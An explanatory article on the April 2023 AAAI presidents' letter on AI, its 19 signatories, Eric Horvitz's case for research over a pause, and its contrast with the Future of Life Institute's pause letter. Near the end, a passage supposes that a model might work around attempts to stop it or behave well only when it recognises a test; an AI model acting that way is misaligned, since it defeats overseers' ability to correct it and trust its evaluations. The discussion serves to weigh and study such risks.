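# The AAAI Presidents' Letter of April 2023, "Working Together on Our Future with AI"

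## What the letter said and who signed it

"Working Together on Our Future with AI" is a five-paragraph open letter that 19 past, sitting and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in April 2023. The presidents described the uses of artificial intelligence, listed their worries about it, and asked governments, companies and their colleagues for more research, more openness and regulation of AI's applications. Little of this was controversial, but the letter drew notice because of its timing and its signatories. Days earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had called for a halt to training the largest AI systems. The presidents' letter came from the leaders of a major scientific society for AI researchers and did not mention a halt.

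AAAI is a membership body with no power over what any laboratory builds. It describes itself as a nonprofit scientific society devoted to understanding "the mechanisms underlying thought and intelligent behavior" and their embodiment in machines, and its stated goals include research and the responsible use of AI. It was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2007. It runs one of the field's large annual conferences, publishes a quarterly magazine and awards prizes. Since 1985, according to its list of past officers, each president has served two years as president-elect, two as president and two as past president. Three people therefore hold a presidential title at any one time, and the three who held one in April 2023 all signed the letter.

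OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. In its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Press reports began a week later, including *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), which *Time* published on 29 March. The presidents' letter followed in early April, probably on the 5th, though the copy on AAAI's website carries no date. On 12 April FLI added a paper of policy recommendations to its letter, which had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

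### The text

The presidents began by saying that recent advances had caused "both excitement and concern" and that they wanted to offer "a balanced perspective" on managing progress in the field. They also wanted to involve more people, from researchers to government agencies, companies and the public. In the full text that AAAI hosts, the aim is for society to "shape the future of AI while managing its risks". In the extract that AAAI ran among its news items, it is to "reap the great promise of AI" while managing those risks. One version is probably a revision of the other, but it is unclear which came first. The difference is small, but the first wording implies that the public should have a say in where the technology goes, whereas the second is mainly a promise of benefits.

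The second paragraph describes AI's benefits, starting with its routine use in running navigation systems, helping with thousands of cancer screenings a day and sorting billions of letters for the postal service. The presidents then wrote that in the previous two years AI had revealed the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins, presumably a reference to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure. They also cited hospital care, fine-grained weather prediction, the development of new materials and ideas for engineers. They expected AI to be "increasingly game-changing" in healthcare, climate, education and engineering, among other fields.

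The presidents listed all five of their concerns in one sentence of the third paragraph: AI systems may make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, provide bad actors with new tools, and affect jobs. They did not rank these concerns, give examples, or estimate how likely or serious each might be. A reader who knew only this list would picture AI as a technology with defects and side effects of the kind that engineers and lawmakers have dealt with before.

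Most of the paragraph is about remedies. The presidents wrote that researchers were already "hard at work" on these problems. Some fixes could come from AI itself, which can provide "trusted oversight and guardrails"; in practice, that means using one system to check or block the output of another. Others could come from two neighbouring fields, cryptography and the design of human-computer interaction. Cryptography is most obviously relevant to privacy, since it lets people protect data or prove where it came from. Interaction design is relevant to errors, because a good interface can help a doctor or a driver notice when a system has gone wrong. The paragraph ends with a single sentence on policy, which covers standards, laws and regulations.

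The requests are in the fourth paragraph, after a call for a "constructive, collaborative, and scientific approach" and an invitation to civil society organisations to weigh in. The presidents asked five things of governments:

- enough resources for scientists to do research on large-scale models
- support for research that combines technical and social questions
- encouragement of best practices in risk assessment
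- regulation of applications
- action against criminal uses of AI

The first item refers to large-scale models, which are trained with so much data and computing power that in 2023 few organisations outside large companies could build one. University scientists could read about these models and use them as customers, but mostly could not train one or look inside it. The presidents wanted public money to change that.

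The letter's item on regulation concerns applications of AI, which means rules for particular uses, such as hiring or housing, rather than rules about which models a company may train. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the signatories, explained the idea at the end of April when Mathews (2023) asked him about government oversight in *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts*. American agencies already enforce laws on road safety and on discrimination in employment and housing, and Horvitz thought they could treat AI as another form of automation under those laws. The presidents' letter doesn't go into this detail, and its only guidance on how to regulate is the word "insightfully".

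The presidents wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise, and to be transparent about the technologies they develop and their work on safety, reliability, fairness and equity. On access, they asked companies only to "engage in developing means" of providing it, which a company could do for years without opening a model to anyone. Researchers did need better access, since most academic AI researchers first saw GPT-4 when the public did. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, recalls studying a confidential early version inside Microsoft in August 2022, seven months before its release, and needing permission to show it to experts in other disciplines.

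The last paragraph addresses the AI research community, naming AAAI and its members. The presidents encouraged them to expand their work on AI's safety, reliability, ethics and effects on society, to reward good research on these subjects, and to include sessions on responsibility and ethics in the main scientific conferences instead of leaving them to specialist workshops. This is the most practical part of the letter, since the signatories and their colleagues could do these things themselves. The requests to governments and companies include no sums of money, deadlines or named agencies, so it would be hard to tell whether anyone had met them.

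### What is missing

The presidents did not mention a pause, FLI or its letter. They named no AI models, including GPT-4, and no AI companies in the text. IBM, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase appear only beside signatures, as employers. The presidents also did not mention human extinction or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. FLI had included loss of control among the opening questions of its pause letter.

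The presidents came closest to any of this when they referred to the "longer-term effects" of AI on people and society. The phrase appears in a description of what existing conferences and workshops already study, and it does not describe a danger.

Horvitz, who became AAAI's president in 2007, had already commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a Californian conference centre that Horvitz chose because biologists had met there in the 1970s to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. According to Horvitz, the meeting led five years later to the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford project that convenes experts every five years to assess the field.

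A likelier reason for the silence is that the signatories disagreed. Bart Selman of Cornell, AAAI's president from 2020 to 2022, is third on the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s list of prominent signatories to the pause letter, after Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Alan Mackworth, president from 2005 to 2007, also signed it. But Horvitz told Mathews that a takeover by machines was the possibility of least concern, and he preferred more research to a pause. A text that all three could sign would have had to leave the matter out. This is an inference, since none of the 19 signatories explained the omission in the letter, but the overlap in names counts against reading the letter as a simple rebuttal of FLI. At the time, MIT Sloan mentioned the two letters together, one as a call for a pause and the other as a call for collaboration, without presenting them as opposed.

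### The signatories

The table gives the terms and affiliations as they stand under the letter.

| Signatory | Term as AAAI president | Affiliation given |
|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi | 2022–2024 | IBM |
| Stephen Smith | 2024–2026 (president-elect) | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bart Selman | 2020–2022 | Cornell University |
| Yolanda Gil | 2018–2020 | University of Southern California |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | 2016–2018 | Arizona State University |
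| Thomas Dietterich | 2014–2016 | Oregon State University |
| Manuela Veloso | 2012–2014 | JPMorgan Chase AI Research |
| Henry Kautz | 2010–2012 | University of Rochester |
| Martha Pollack | 2009–2010 | none |
| Eric Horvitz | 2007–2009 | Microsoft |
| Alan Mackworth | 2005–2007 | University of British Columbia |
| Ron Brachman | 2003–2005 | Cornell University |
| Tom Mitchell | 2001–2003 | Carnegie Mellon University |
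| Bruce Buchanan | 1999–2001 | University of Pittsburgh |
| Randall Davis | 1995–1997 | MIT |
| Barbara Grosz | 1993–1995 | Harvard University |
| Patrick Hayes | 1991–1993 | none |
| Raj Reddy | 1987–1989 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Ed Feigenbaum | 1980–1981 | Stanford University |

All 19 living AAAI presidents signed the letter, counting Smith, who had not yet taken office. The other eight of the 27 presidents AAAI had chosen by April 2023 had died: Allen Newell in 1992, Woody Bledsoe in 1995, John McCarthy in 2011, David Waltz in 2012, Marvin Minsky in 2016, Daniel Bobrow in 2017, and Nils Nilsson and Patrick Winston in 2019. The signatories' terms run from the society's second year to its next presidency, and they built their careers on very different kinds of AI. Feigenbaum, for example, became known for expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists,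 decades before anyone trained a large language model.

Fourteen of the 19 signatories listed university affiliations, all but one in the United States. Three worked for companies: Rossi at IBM, Horvitz at Microsoft and Veloso at JPMorgan Chase. Pollack and Hayes gave no affiliation, although Pollack was president of Cornell University at the time. The requests for research funding for large-scale models and access to corporate ones would have helped university researchers directly, so most signatories were asking for something their own profession lacked. Horvitz's position was different because Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and was already putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine. A pause would have hurt Microsoft considerably, and the requests for access and transparency would have hurt it to some extent too.

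### Whether it was AAAI's position

A one-sentence disclaimer below the names states that the views are those of the signatories and "do not necessarily reflect those of their institutions". Its clearest purpose is to keep IBM, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the universities from being bound by what their employees signed. It is less clear whether "institutions" also covers AAAI. The rest of the text suggests that the presidents were not speaking for the society. They introduced themselves as researchers who had held leadership positions in it, and in the final paragraph they urged AAAI to do more, which would be odd if they were writing on its behalf. The letter does not mention a vote by the members or by the society's executive council. It also does not name a lead author or explain how the 19 signatories settled the wording.

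It would be too strong to call the letter AAAI's position, because the society's several thousand members had not endorsed it. AAAI did publish it on its website and news page, and the signatures of the president, the president-elect and the immediate past president gave it about as much authority as a statement can have without a formal vote. But some prominent members had publicly taken the other side by signing FLI's call for a pause. FLI's list of signatories identifies several as AAAI fellows, an honour the society gives for distinguished work in the field.

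## The case for more research instead of a pause

The presidents did not argue against a pause in their letter, but Eric Horvitz, one of the signatories, did so a few weeks later in an interview that *Fortune* published on 30 April 2023. The interview is the fullest defence of the letter's approach by anyone who signed it, though Horvitz was speaking for himself and not for the other 18 presidents.

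Horvitz respected the people who had signed the pause letter, thought their concern reasonable, and agreed that nobody yet understood everything that happens inside a large language model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) saw that ignorance as a reason to stop building larger models, while Horvitz wanted to study the existing ones harder and said he would prefer "an acceleration of research and development". The two sides even used some of the same evidence. When FLI wrote that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, it cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper on GPT-4 that Horvitz co-wrote.

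### Horvitz's arguments

Horvitz called the request for a pause "very ill-defined". He thought anyone proposing one should say which aspects of AI work ought to stop and why, and should compare the benefits and drawbacks of stopping with those of investigating further. This criticism is only partly fair, because FLI named its target (training systems more powerful than GPT-4) and gave its reasons. But the pause letter didn't say how to measure power, and a laboratory can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it. FLI later suggested estimating power from the amount of computation in a training run, which a laboratory knows in advance.

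He also doubted that a six-month pause was feasible, and many people who had signed the pause letter agreed with him. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. One of them, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, thought companies would not stop because they did not trust each other to do the same. The study was MIT coursework with a small, self-selected sample, but everyone in it had signed the letter, so their doubts are more telling than a critic's would be. Most had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and Horvitz liked the letter as an expression of anxiety about the speed of progress.

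He also complained that a period as short as six months "doesn't really mean very much", which is a weaker objection. FLI had asked for at least six months, and someone who thinks that is too short could just as easily argue for a longer pause.

Horvitz's next argument was about open-source software, which anyone can download and run. Soon after OpenAI made its image generator DALL-E 2 available, he said, two or three open-source versions appeared, some better in certain ways. Telling companies to stop has no effect on people who already run their own copies. This is a good argument about faked pictures, which Mathews had asked about, but it's less convincing about the systems FLI wanted to halt. Those systems did not exist yet, few organisations could have built them, and a pause would at least have delayed open-source copies.

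Horvitz disliked seeing models "cloistered within companies" when more scientists could be examining them. He pointed to a Microsoft programme that gave university researchers access to some of the company's biggest models. But he did not want companies to release raw models openly. Microsoft and OpenAI had worked hard to reduce false statements, stereotypes and toxic language in their products, and raw models would lack those controls. One drawback of sharing models with academics instead is that companies still decide who may study them and on what terms.

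Horvitz also defended learning from limited releases. Microsoft's staff had tried to make its Bing chatbot misbehave before release, but some early users pushed it harder, keeping single conversations going for hours. He said Microsoft learned quite a bit from them. Engineers improve most software this way, which works when the failures are small enough to fix afterwards. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". If so, learning from early users would not be enough.

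The case for research over a pause depends largely on which risks one considers most serious. Horvitz was perhaps most worried about people using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation, which he said was already happening and could erode democracies. He was least worried about machines outsmarting humans in a way they could not escape. If that ranking is right, halting the next model would do little, because the tools that do the damage are already in use. Horvitz did not entirely dismiss the risk that worried him least, since a month later he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make preventing extinction from AI a global priority.

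Horvitz's own work on disinformation is an example of the research he meant. In January 2019 he showed deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated videos, to Tony Hall, then head of the BBC. The meeting led to a project to certify where a recording comes from, so that viewers could check that nobody had altered it between the camera and the screen. By 2023 the groups writing standards for this certification had more than 1,000 members. Horvitz did not think this would be enough, and expected that new regulations would probably be needed too.

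That expectation fits poorly with his preference for regulating AI by its uses, through existing agencies. Those agencies have decades of experience, and they can apply a law against hiring discrimination without defining a "powerful" model. But none of the agencies and laws he listed deals with political disinformation, which is near the top of his list of worries. Rules about uses also take effect only once someone is using the system, so they can't address a danger that arises while a company is training or testing it.

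### Other signatories on slowing down

Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time of the letter, expressed a similar view in public. On 8 February 2024 she took part in a debate at the World AI Cannes Festival called "Should we slow down research on AI?" Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, argued that humanity had already decided to treat some technologies, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research, with special care. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that Rossi disagreed that AI was in the same class as nuclear weapons.

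Rossi had less faith in regulation than Horvitz did. In *Interview with Francesca Rossi* (Rafai, 2024), published the next month, she said that regulation was essential but "extremely slow compared to the pace of the technology", and that it would not solve every problem. She also wanted companies to write internal rules, supported by shared standards, certification and audits, which might move faster than legislation. A supporter of the pause could instead conclude that if the law can't keep up, the technology should slow down.

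Mackworth and Selman disagreed directly with Horvitz by signing the pause letter. The history of AAAI's own panel shows that Selman had been thinking about restrictions on AI for years.

### The panel of 2008–09

Seven of the 2023 signatories had worked together on these questions before. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel participants, including Dietterich, Grosz, Horvitz, Mackworth, Mitchell, Selman and Veloso. Horvitz commissioned the panel as AAAI president and chaired it with Selman.

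The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described "overall skepticism" among the panellists about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, a process in which computers design ever more intelligent successors. One of the panel's three subgroups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panellists still saw value in some research on these larger concerns, including better methods for verifying what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could estimate its likelihood.

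The shorter-term list closely resembles what the presidents wrote 14 years later. It covered privacy, better collaboration between people and machines, and malicious use by criminals or hostile governments, with cryptography among the defences. In 2009 the chairs knew of no cases of such malicious use of AI, but by 2023 Horvitz was describing it as already happening.

The chairs also explained why AI differed from recombinant DNA, a technique for modifying genetic material. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had met during a moratorium on their research and urgently needed to deal with fast-moving developments. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. This was a sensible reason not to consider a moratorium in 2009, but it depended on progress staying slow. In April 2023 Horvitz told Mathews that AI was "going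 faster than we thought", so he could no longer use slow progress as a reason to oppose a pause, though he could still oppose one on other grounds.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had found outside warnings too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

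Selman nevertheless thought restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to genetics. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, which physical containment largely addressed. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because it also has ordinary uses in driving and trading. Selman preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that monitor them. This is a better argument for regulating applications than any Horvitz gave in his interview, yet Selman went on to sign the pause letter.

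### Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015

Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2014, the year Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz responded in January 2015 with a blog post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They published a longer version that October in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

The early text annoyed some readers with the sentence "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact." In *(misleading title removed)*, a discussion on a forum whose members follow AI risk closely, one critic complained that Dietterich and Horvitz had not engaged with the idea that controlling a superintelligent system would be a different kind of problem as well as a harder one. The critic suspected they did not believe such a system was possible. Others replied that the quotation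 was misleading without the call for more safety work that followed it, and noted that both men were near the top of the list of signatories to an earlier FLI open letter calling for research on making AI safe. In 2015, then, FLI and two future signatories of the presidents' letter were asking for much the same thing.

The October version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), does not include the sentence about science fiction. Dietterich and Horvitz thought the danger of loss of control was slight and distant, but they wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating it. Their technical reason for doubt was that an intelligence explosion seemed to conflict with what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. They admitted that nobody had formally studied the possibility, and that a system redesigning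 itself might still make significant jumps in ability.

They also described dangers that need no superintelligence. An autonomous program with access to financial markets, large weapons systems or equipment for synthesising molecules could do great harm without being especially clever. Most of the article, though, concerns five nearer problems:

- programming errors
- cyberattacks
- systems that follow an instruction too literally, like a self-driving car that speeds because its passenger is in a hurry
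- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

Dietterich and Horvitz did accept a kind of precaution. They wrote that people must be confident AI could survive large-scale cyberattacks before putting it in control of high-stakes decisions. This would delay a use of AI without restricting its development, and the presidents made the same distinction in 2023 when they asked for regulation of applications. On loss of control, Dietterich and Horvitz proposed studying the risk first and adopting safety practices if it proved significant. They did not say how much evidence that would take or who would decide.

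### Whether research would also speed up AI

Research on large models can make them more capable, which is a problem for the research-first position. Horvitz is open to this objection because he asked for faster research and development in general. Safety work is also hard to separate from product work. Horvitz described making OpenAI's models more accurate and less toxic as "polishing" them for consumers and for Microsoft's products. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in one sense, but it also sells better and helps pay for a larger successor.

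A defender of the presidents could reply that much of the research they wanted doesn't require a larger model. University scientists can test an existing system for bias or study how it reaches its answers. FLI also asked laboratories to focus on making current systems safer and easier to interpret. Later collaborations suggest that the two sides did have common ground. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, joined Horvitz and two members of the 2008–09 panel to write *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a list of ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice.

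The reply is less convincing on timing. If companies keep training larger models while scientists study the current ones, the science has to keep pace. It seems not to have done so by June 2024, when Horvitz wrote that neural networks' abilities were emerging faster than the understanding of their underlying principles. He hoped theory would catch up with observation over the next decade, which is a long time in a field where companies release new models every year.

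### Conflicts of interest

Some of the people arguing against a pause worked for companies it would have affected. Horvitz was a senior leader of Microsoft's multibillion-dollar AI effort. Rossi led IBM's work on AI ethics and represented the company when she addressed an Italian parliamentary inquiry in October 2023, in *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all’Intelligenza Artificiale* ("How to support a responsible approach to artificial intelligence"). Regulating applications, which both the presidents and Horvitz favoured, would have left these companies free to train any model.

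The position's long history is a partial answer. Horvitz already worked at Microsoft when he was calling for research into AI's risks in 2009, but that was long before the company sold a chatbot. Dietterich, his co-author in 2015, was a university professor. Employment was also a rather poor predictor of people's views. The prominent signatories of the pause letter included three research scientists at DeepMind, one of them a co-founder of FLI, and Grady Booch, who like Rossi held the title of IBM Fellow. Mathews noted that a few Microsoft engineers had also signed.

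Both sides included people with commercial interests. Emad Mostaque, who signed the pause letter, ran Stability AI, a competitor of OpenAI. A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given companies that were behind OpenAI time to catch up.

Horvitz's job at Microsoft matters most where readers have to take his word for something. In March 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team. Horvitz told Mathews that the team was small and "quite peripheral", and estimated that more than 120 people had worked on making the Bing chatbot and related products safe. Outsiders could not easily check either claim. His employer does not affect the merit of his points about open-source copies and the vagueness of the GPT-4 threshold, which readers could check for themselves.

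## The case for a pause, and where the two letters part

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based its case for a pause on the competition between AI laboratories, which it said were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control. It thought a technology that might change the history of life on Earth needed planning to match, and that nobody was doing that planning.

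FLI put the burden of proof on developers. Its letter said laboratories should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the risks. This confidence must be well justified, with stronger grounds for systems that could have larger effects. FLI did not think any laboratory could meet this test for a system more powerful than GPT-4, so it asked all of them to stop training such systems for at least six months.

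The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), posted on 31 March, gave a reason for wanting everyone to stop together. FLI's staff believed that the companies would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

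OpenAI had already accepted part of this reasoning. It had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and that the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI quoted the passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now", so it only had to argue with OpenAI about timing.

FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI claimed that this standard had ample legal precedent, but the example it gave was a set of OECD principles that require only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". That standard is considerably weaker, since most people consider the risk posed by a car reasonable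 without thinking cars are safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

FLI wrote that its proposal did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and its staff added that companies could keep selling their existing systems. Researchers would also keep working, with more effort on making current systems accurate, interpretable and robust. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom FLI consulted on the text, described a slightly broader pause to the World Economic Forum. He wanted a pause on both developing and releasing more powerful models, so that regulation could catch up.

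FLI pointed out that society had held back human cloning, changes to the human germline and some research that makes viruses more dangerous. Its staff also cited the halt to recombinant DNA experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975, and credited it with helping biotechnology advance later. These examples show that scientists can stop, but they are imperfect guides to AI in 2023 because none of them involved several large companies competing to sell a popular product.

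### The signatures

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatures on the day the news broke. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now shows 31,810 on its page for the letter. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 in their 2023 study of the signatories, which does not match FLI's counts and may include names that FLI had not checked. FLI had reason to check because the letter had circulated on social media before its planned release and some people had maliciously added the names of others.

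FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. A signature therefore shows that someone supported the letter on balance, but not that they would have chosen its wording or its remedy.

### The letters compared

| | Presidents' letter | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Errors, bias, loss of privacy, new tools for bad actors, effects on jobs | Propaganda, automation of jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control |
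| Training of large models | No limit | A halt beyond GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Governments | Fund research, regulate applications, act against criminal uses | Impose a moratorium if necessary, create AI regulators, track computing power, make developers liable for harm |
| Companies | Give university researchers access, share information about safety work | Stop training, then write safety protocols with outside experts |
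| Research | More work on large-scale models, safety, ethics and social effects | A shift towards making current systems safer, with public money for safety research |

Both groups wanted governments to regulate AI and pay for research to make it safer. Both worried about jobs and misuse. A government that carried out everything in the presidents' letter would have done a fair amount of what FLI wanted.

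The two letters wanted different regulation, though. The presidents asked only for rules on applications, while FLI also wanted regulators to monitor highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, which would let them act before anyone had found a use for a new model. The presidents also asked companies to open their models to university researchers. FLI didn't ask for this, but it came closest in calling for outside auditors, who would need some access to do their job.

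### Selman's two signatures

Bart Selman of Cornell, a former AAAI president, signed both letters without contradicting himself. The presidents did not oppose a pause, and governments and companies could have met all their requests during one. For example, university researchers could have studied GPT-4 while OpenAI held off training its successor. A person can also want regulators to control both the uses of AI and the training of the largest models.

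Selman does not seem to have explained publicly why he signed both letters. The closest he came was in a short, undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Bart Selman*, where he explained why he cared about existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. He wrote that "we cannot fully understand the future path of AI" and that researchers therefore needed resources to guard against such risks. He thus began with FLI's premise and proposed something close to the presidents' remedy. He listed safety and interpretability among his research interests, but the profile does not mention a pause.

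Alan Mackworth, the other former president who signed both letters, has been blunter about the technology. In UBC Magazine's *Collective Wisdom*, a collection of short opinions from professors at the University of British Columbia, he called generative AI "a dangerous Trojan horse, stuffed full of risks and harms". He listed bias, fraud, deepfakes, disinformation, manipulation and the theft of intellectual property. Most of these would fit in the presidents' letter, and none depends on AI escaping human control.

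The two letters therefore don't contradict each other, and the disagreement is about priorities. Someone who thinks a pause is urgent will find the presidents' letter inadequate even if every sentence in it is right, while those who consider a pause a distraction, as Horvitz did, will want the presidents' requests without FLI's.

### Loss of control

FLI and the presidents gave loss of control very different weight. FLI's staff assumed that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible and would come sooner than many people expected, though they admitted they might be wrong. Their case for a pause doesn't depend on certainty, because an unnecessary pause would delay progress by a few months, while failing to pause when it was necessary might be impossible to reverse.

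James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, took this reasoning much further when he told Struckman and Kupiec that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity. But nobody knows how to measure that chance, so a sceptic who puts it at one in a million and a supporter who puts it at one in ten can both accept Koppel's rule and still disagree about what to do. The rule would also justify a pause much longer than six months, since six months of work might not bring the risk below 1%.

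Other critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong danger. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described the pause letter as "dripping with #AIHype", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*. These critics argued that language models were nowhere near threatening humanity, and that talk of a distant catastrophe drew attention away from bias and misinformation in systems already in use. FLI's staff replied that they cared about those harms too and had supported the European Union's AI Act, which deals with many of them. That is a fair defense of FLI's own work, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, which was about where the public and politicians would direct their attention.

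Fear of losing control of AI did not reliably predict whether someone supported the pause. Many who signed the pause letter were not especially worried about loss of control, and a large majority of Struckman and Kupiec's contributors did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of the letter. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who was more concerned about political division, phishing and automation. Horvitz opposed the pause but signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as Selman did.

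The signatories agreed more about how little anyone understood large models. Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, the first author of the GPT-4 paper that Horvitz co-wrote, whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." That ignorance makes it hard to rule out danger from a more capable successor, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 had such goals, and a chatbot that nobody understands may still be harmless.

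Developers could test FLI's case by predicting, before they train a model, what it will be able to do and whether it will accept correction, and then letting outsiders check the predictions. Consistently accurate predictions for increasingly capable models would weaken the case, while repeated surprises would strengthen it, especially if a model worked around attempts to stop it. The tests would have to resemble real use closely, since a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

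### A halt in training or access to models

FLI and the presidents both wanted more safety research, but FLI thought it was held back by a lack of time, while the presidents thought it was held back by a lack of resources and access. FLI argued that companies were building new systems faster than anyone could understand the old ones, so researchers and regulators needed the companies to slow down.

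Six months is not much time for a field as small as alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Struckman and Kupiec cited a *Time* estimate that only 80 to 120 people worldwide were working on it full-time. In half a year that group could do 40 to 60 person-years of work, about what a medium-sized company does in a few months. The total would have been larger if laboratories had moved their own engineers to safety work, as FLI wanted, but laboratories could instead have had those engineers prepare the next training run.

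Access has the opposite weakness, since it would bring many more people into the work without giving them more time to do it. A university group that received GPT-4 in mid-2023 might have needed a year to study it properly, and by then companies could have been about to replace it.

It is also unclear how much researchers can learn about future systems from present ones. FLI described large models as unpredictable, with "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear as models grow without anyone having planned them. This is a good reason to be careful about training larger models. But if the dangerous behaviour appears only in larger models, researchers can't study it directly during a pause. FLI's case for a pause is stronger if what researchers learn from current models also applies to later ones.

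Researchers could test whether safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. They would develop a method on an older model, record how well they expect it to work on a newer one, and check the result. If most methods carried over, time spent on existing models would be very valuable. If most failed, researchers would need early access to each new model, perhaps during training, and a pause would help mainly by giving regulators time. A company could test the value of access more directly by opening one model to a randomly chosen subset of the qualified research groups that apply, then comparing their discoveries with those the other groups make without access.

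Some signatories wanted a mixture of the two. Phillip Isola of MIT told Struckman and Kupiec he would be more comfortable with AI development only in research, though he admitted it was hard to separate research from commerce. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), wanted strong regulation of industry that did not inhibit research. Both proposals would leave scientists free, whereas FLI's pause would have stopped anyone, including a university, from training a model above its threshold.

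### Whether six months was feasible and useful

Struckman and Kupiec provide the best evidence on what signatories expected. Their contributors had very little hope that companies would stop, and many did not like the request. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that FLI asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, and Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". They signed anyway because they wanted developers, politicians or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, had a more practical hope. He thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", so that a manager who wanted to delay a product could point to a thousand experts.

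The study's sample was narrow. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they knew those messages would arrive. About a quarter of the 143 people they contacted replied. The results therefore over-represent MIT and people willing to talk to students about AI, and include almost none of the tens of thousands who signed later.

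A pause may have been possible even though the signatories did not expect one. A signatory who assumes that nobody will stop has little reason to press for a pause, and a company that hears signatories say so has little reason to take the request seriously.

Others also doubted that a pause would work. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, responded to talk of pulling the plug by telling Axios, "I'm not sure there is a single plug." Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, thought a moratorium could work only if governments stepped in, which he opposed because he thought it would harm competition and set a terrible precedent. FLI agreed that governments would be needed if the companies failed to act, but disagreed with Ng about whether government action would be good.

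Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives industry funding, argued that a pause would give China an advantage. FLI's staff answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They also conceded that the new institutions they wanted would take longer than six months to build, and that the pause was partly a way to direct political will. But a pause too short for rivals to catch up may also be too short to finish much of the safety work. Both answers can be true, because writing rules can take less time than building data centres, but FLI never showed that six months was the right length.

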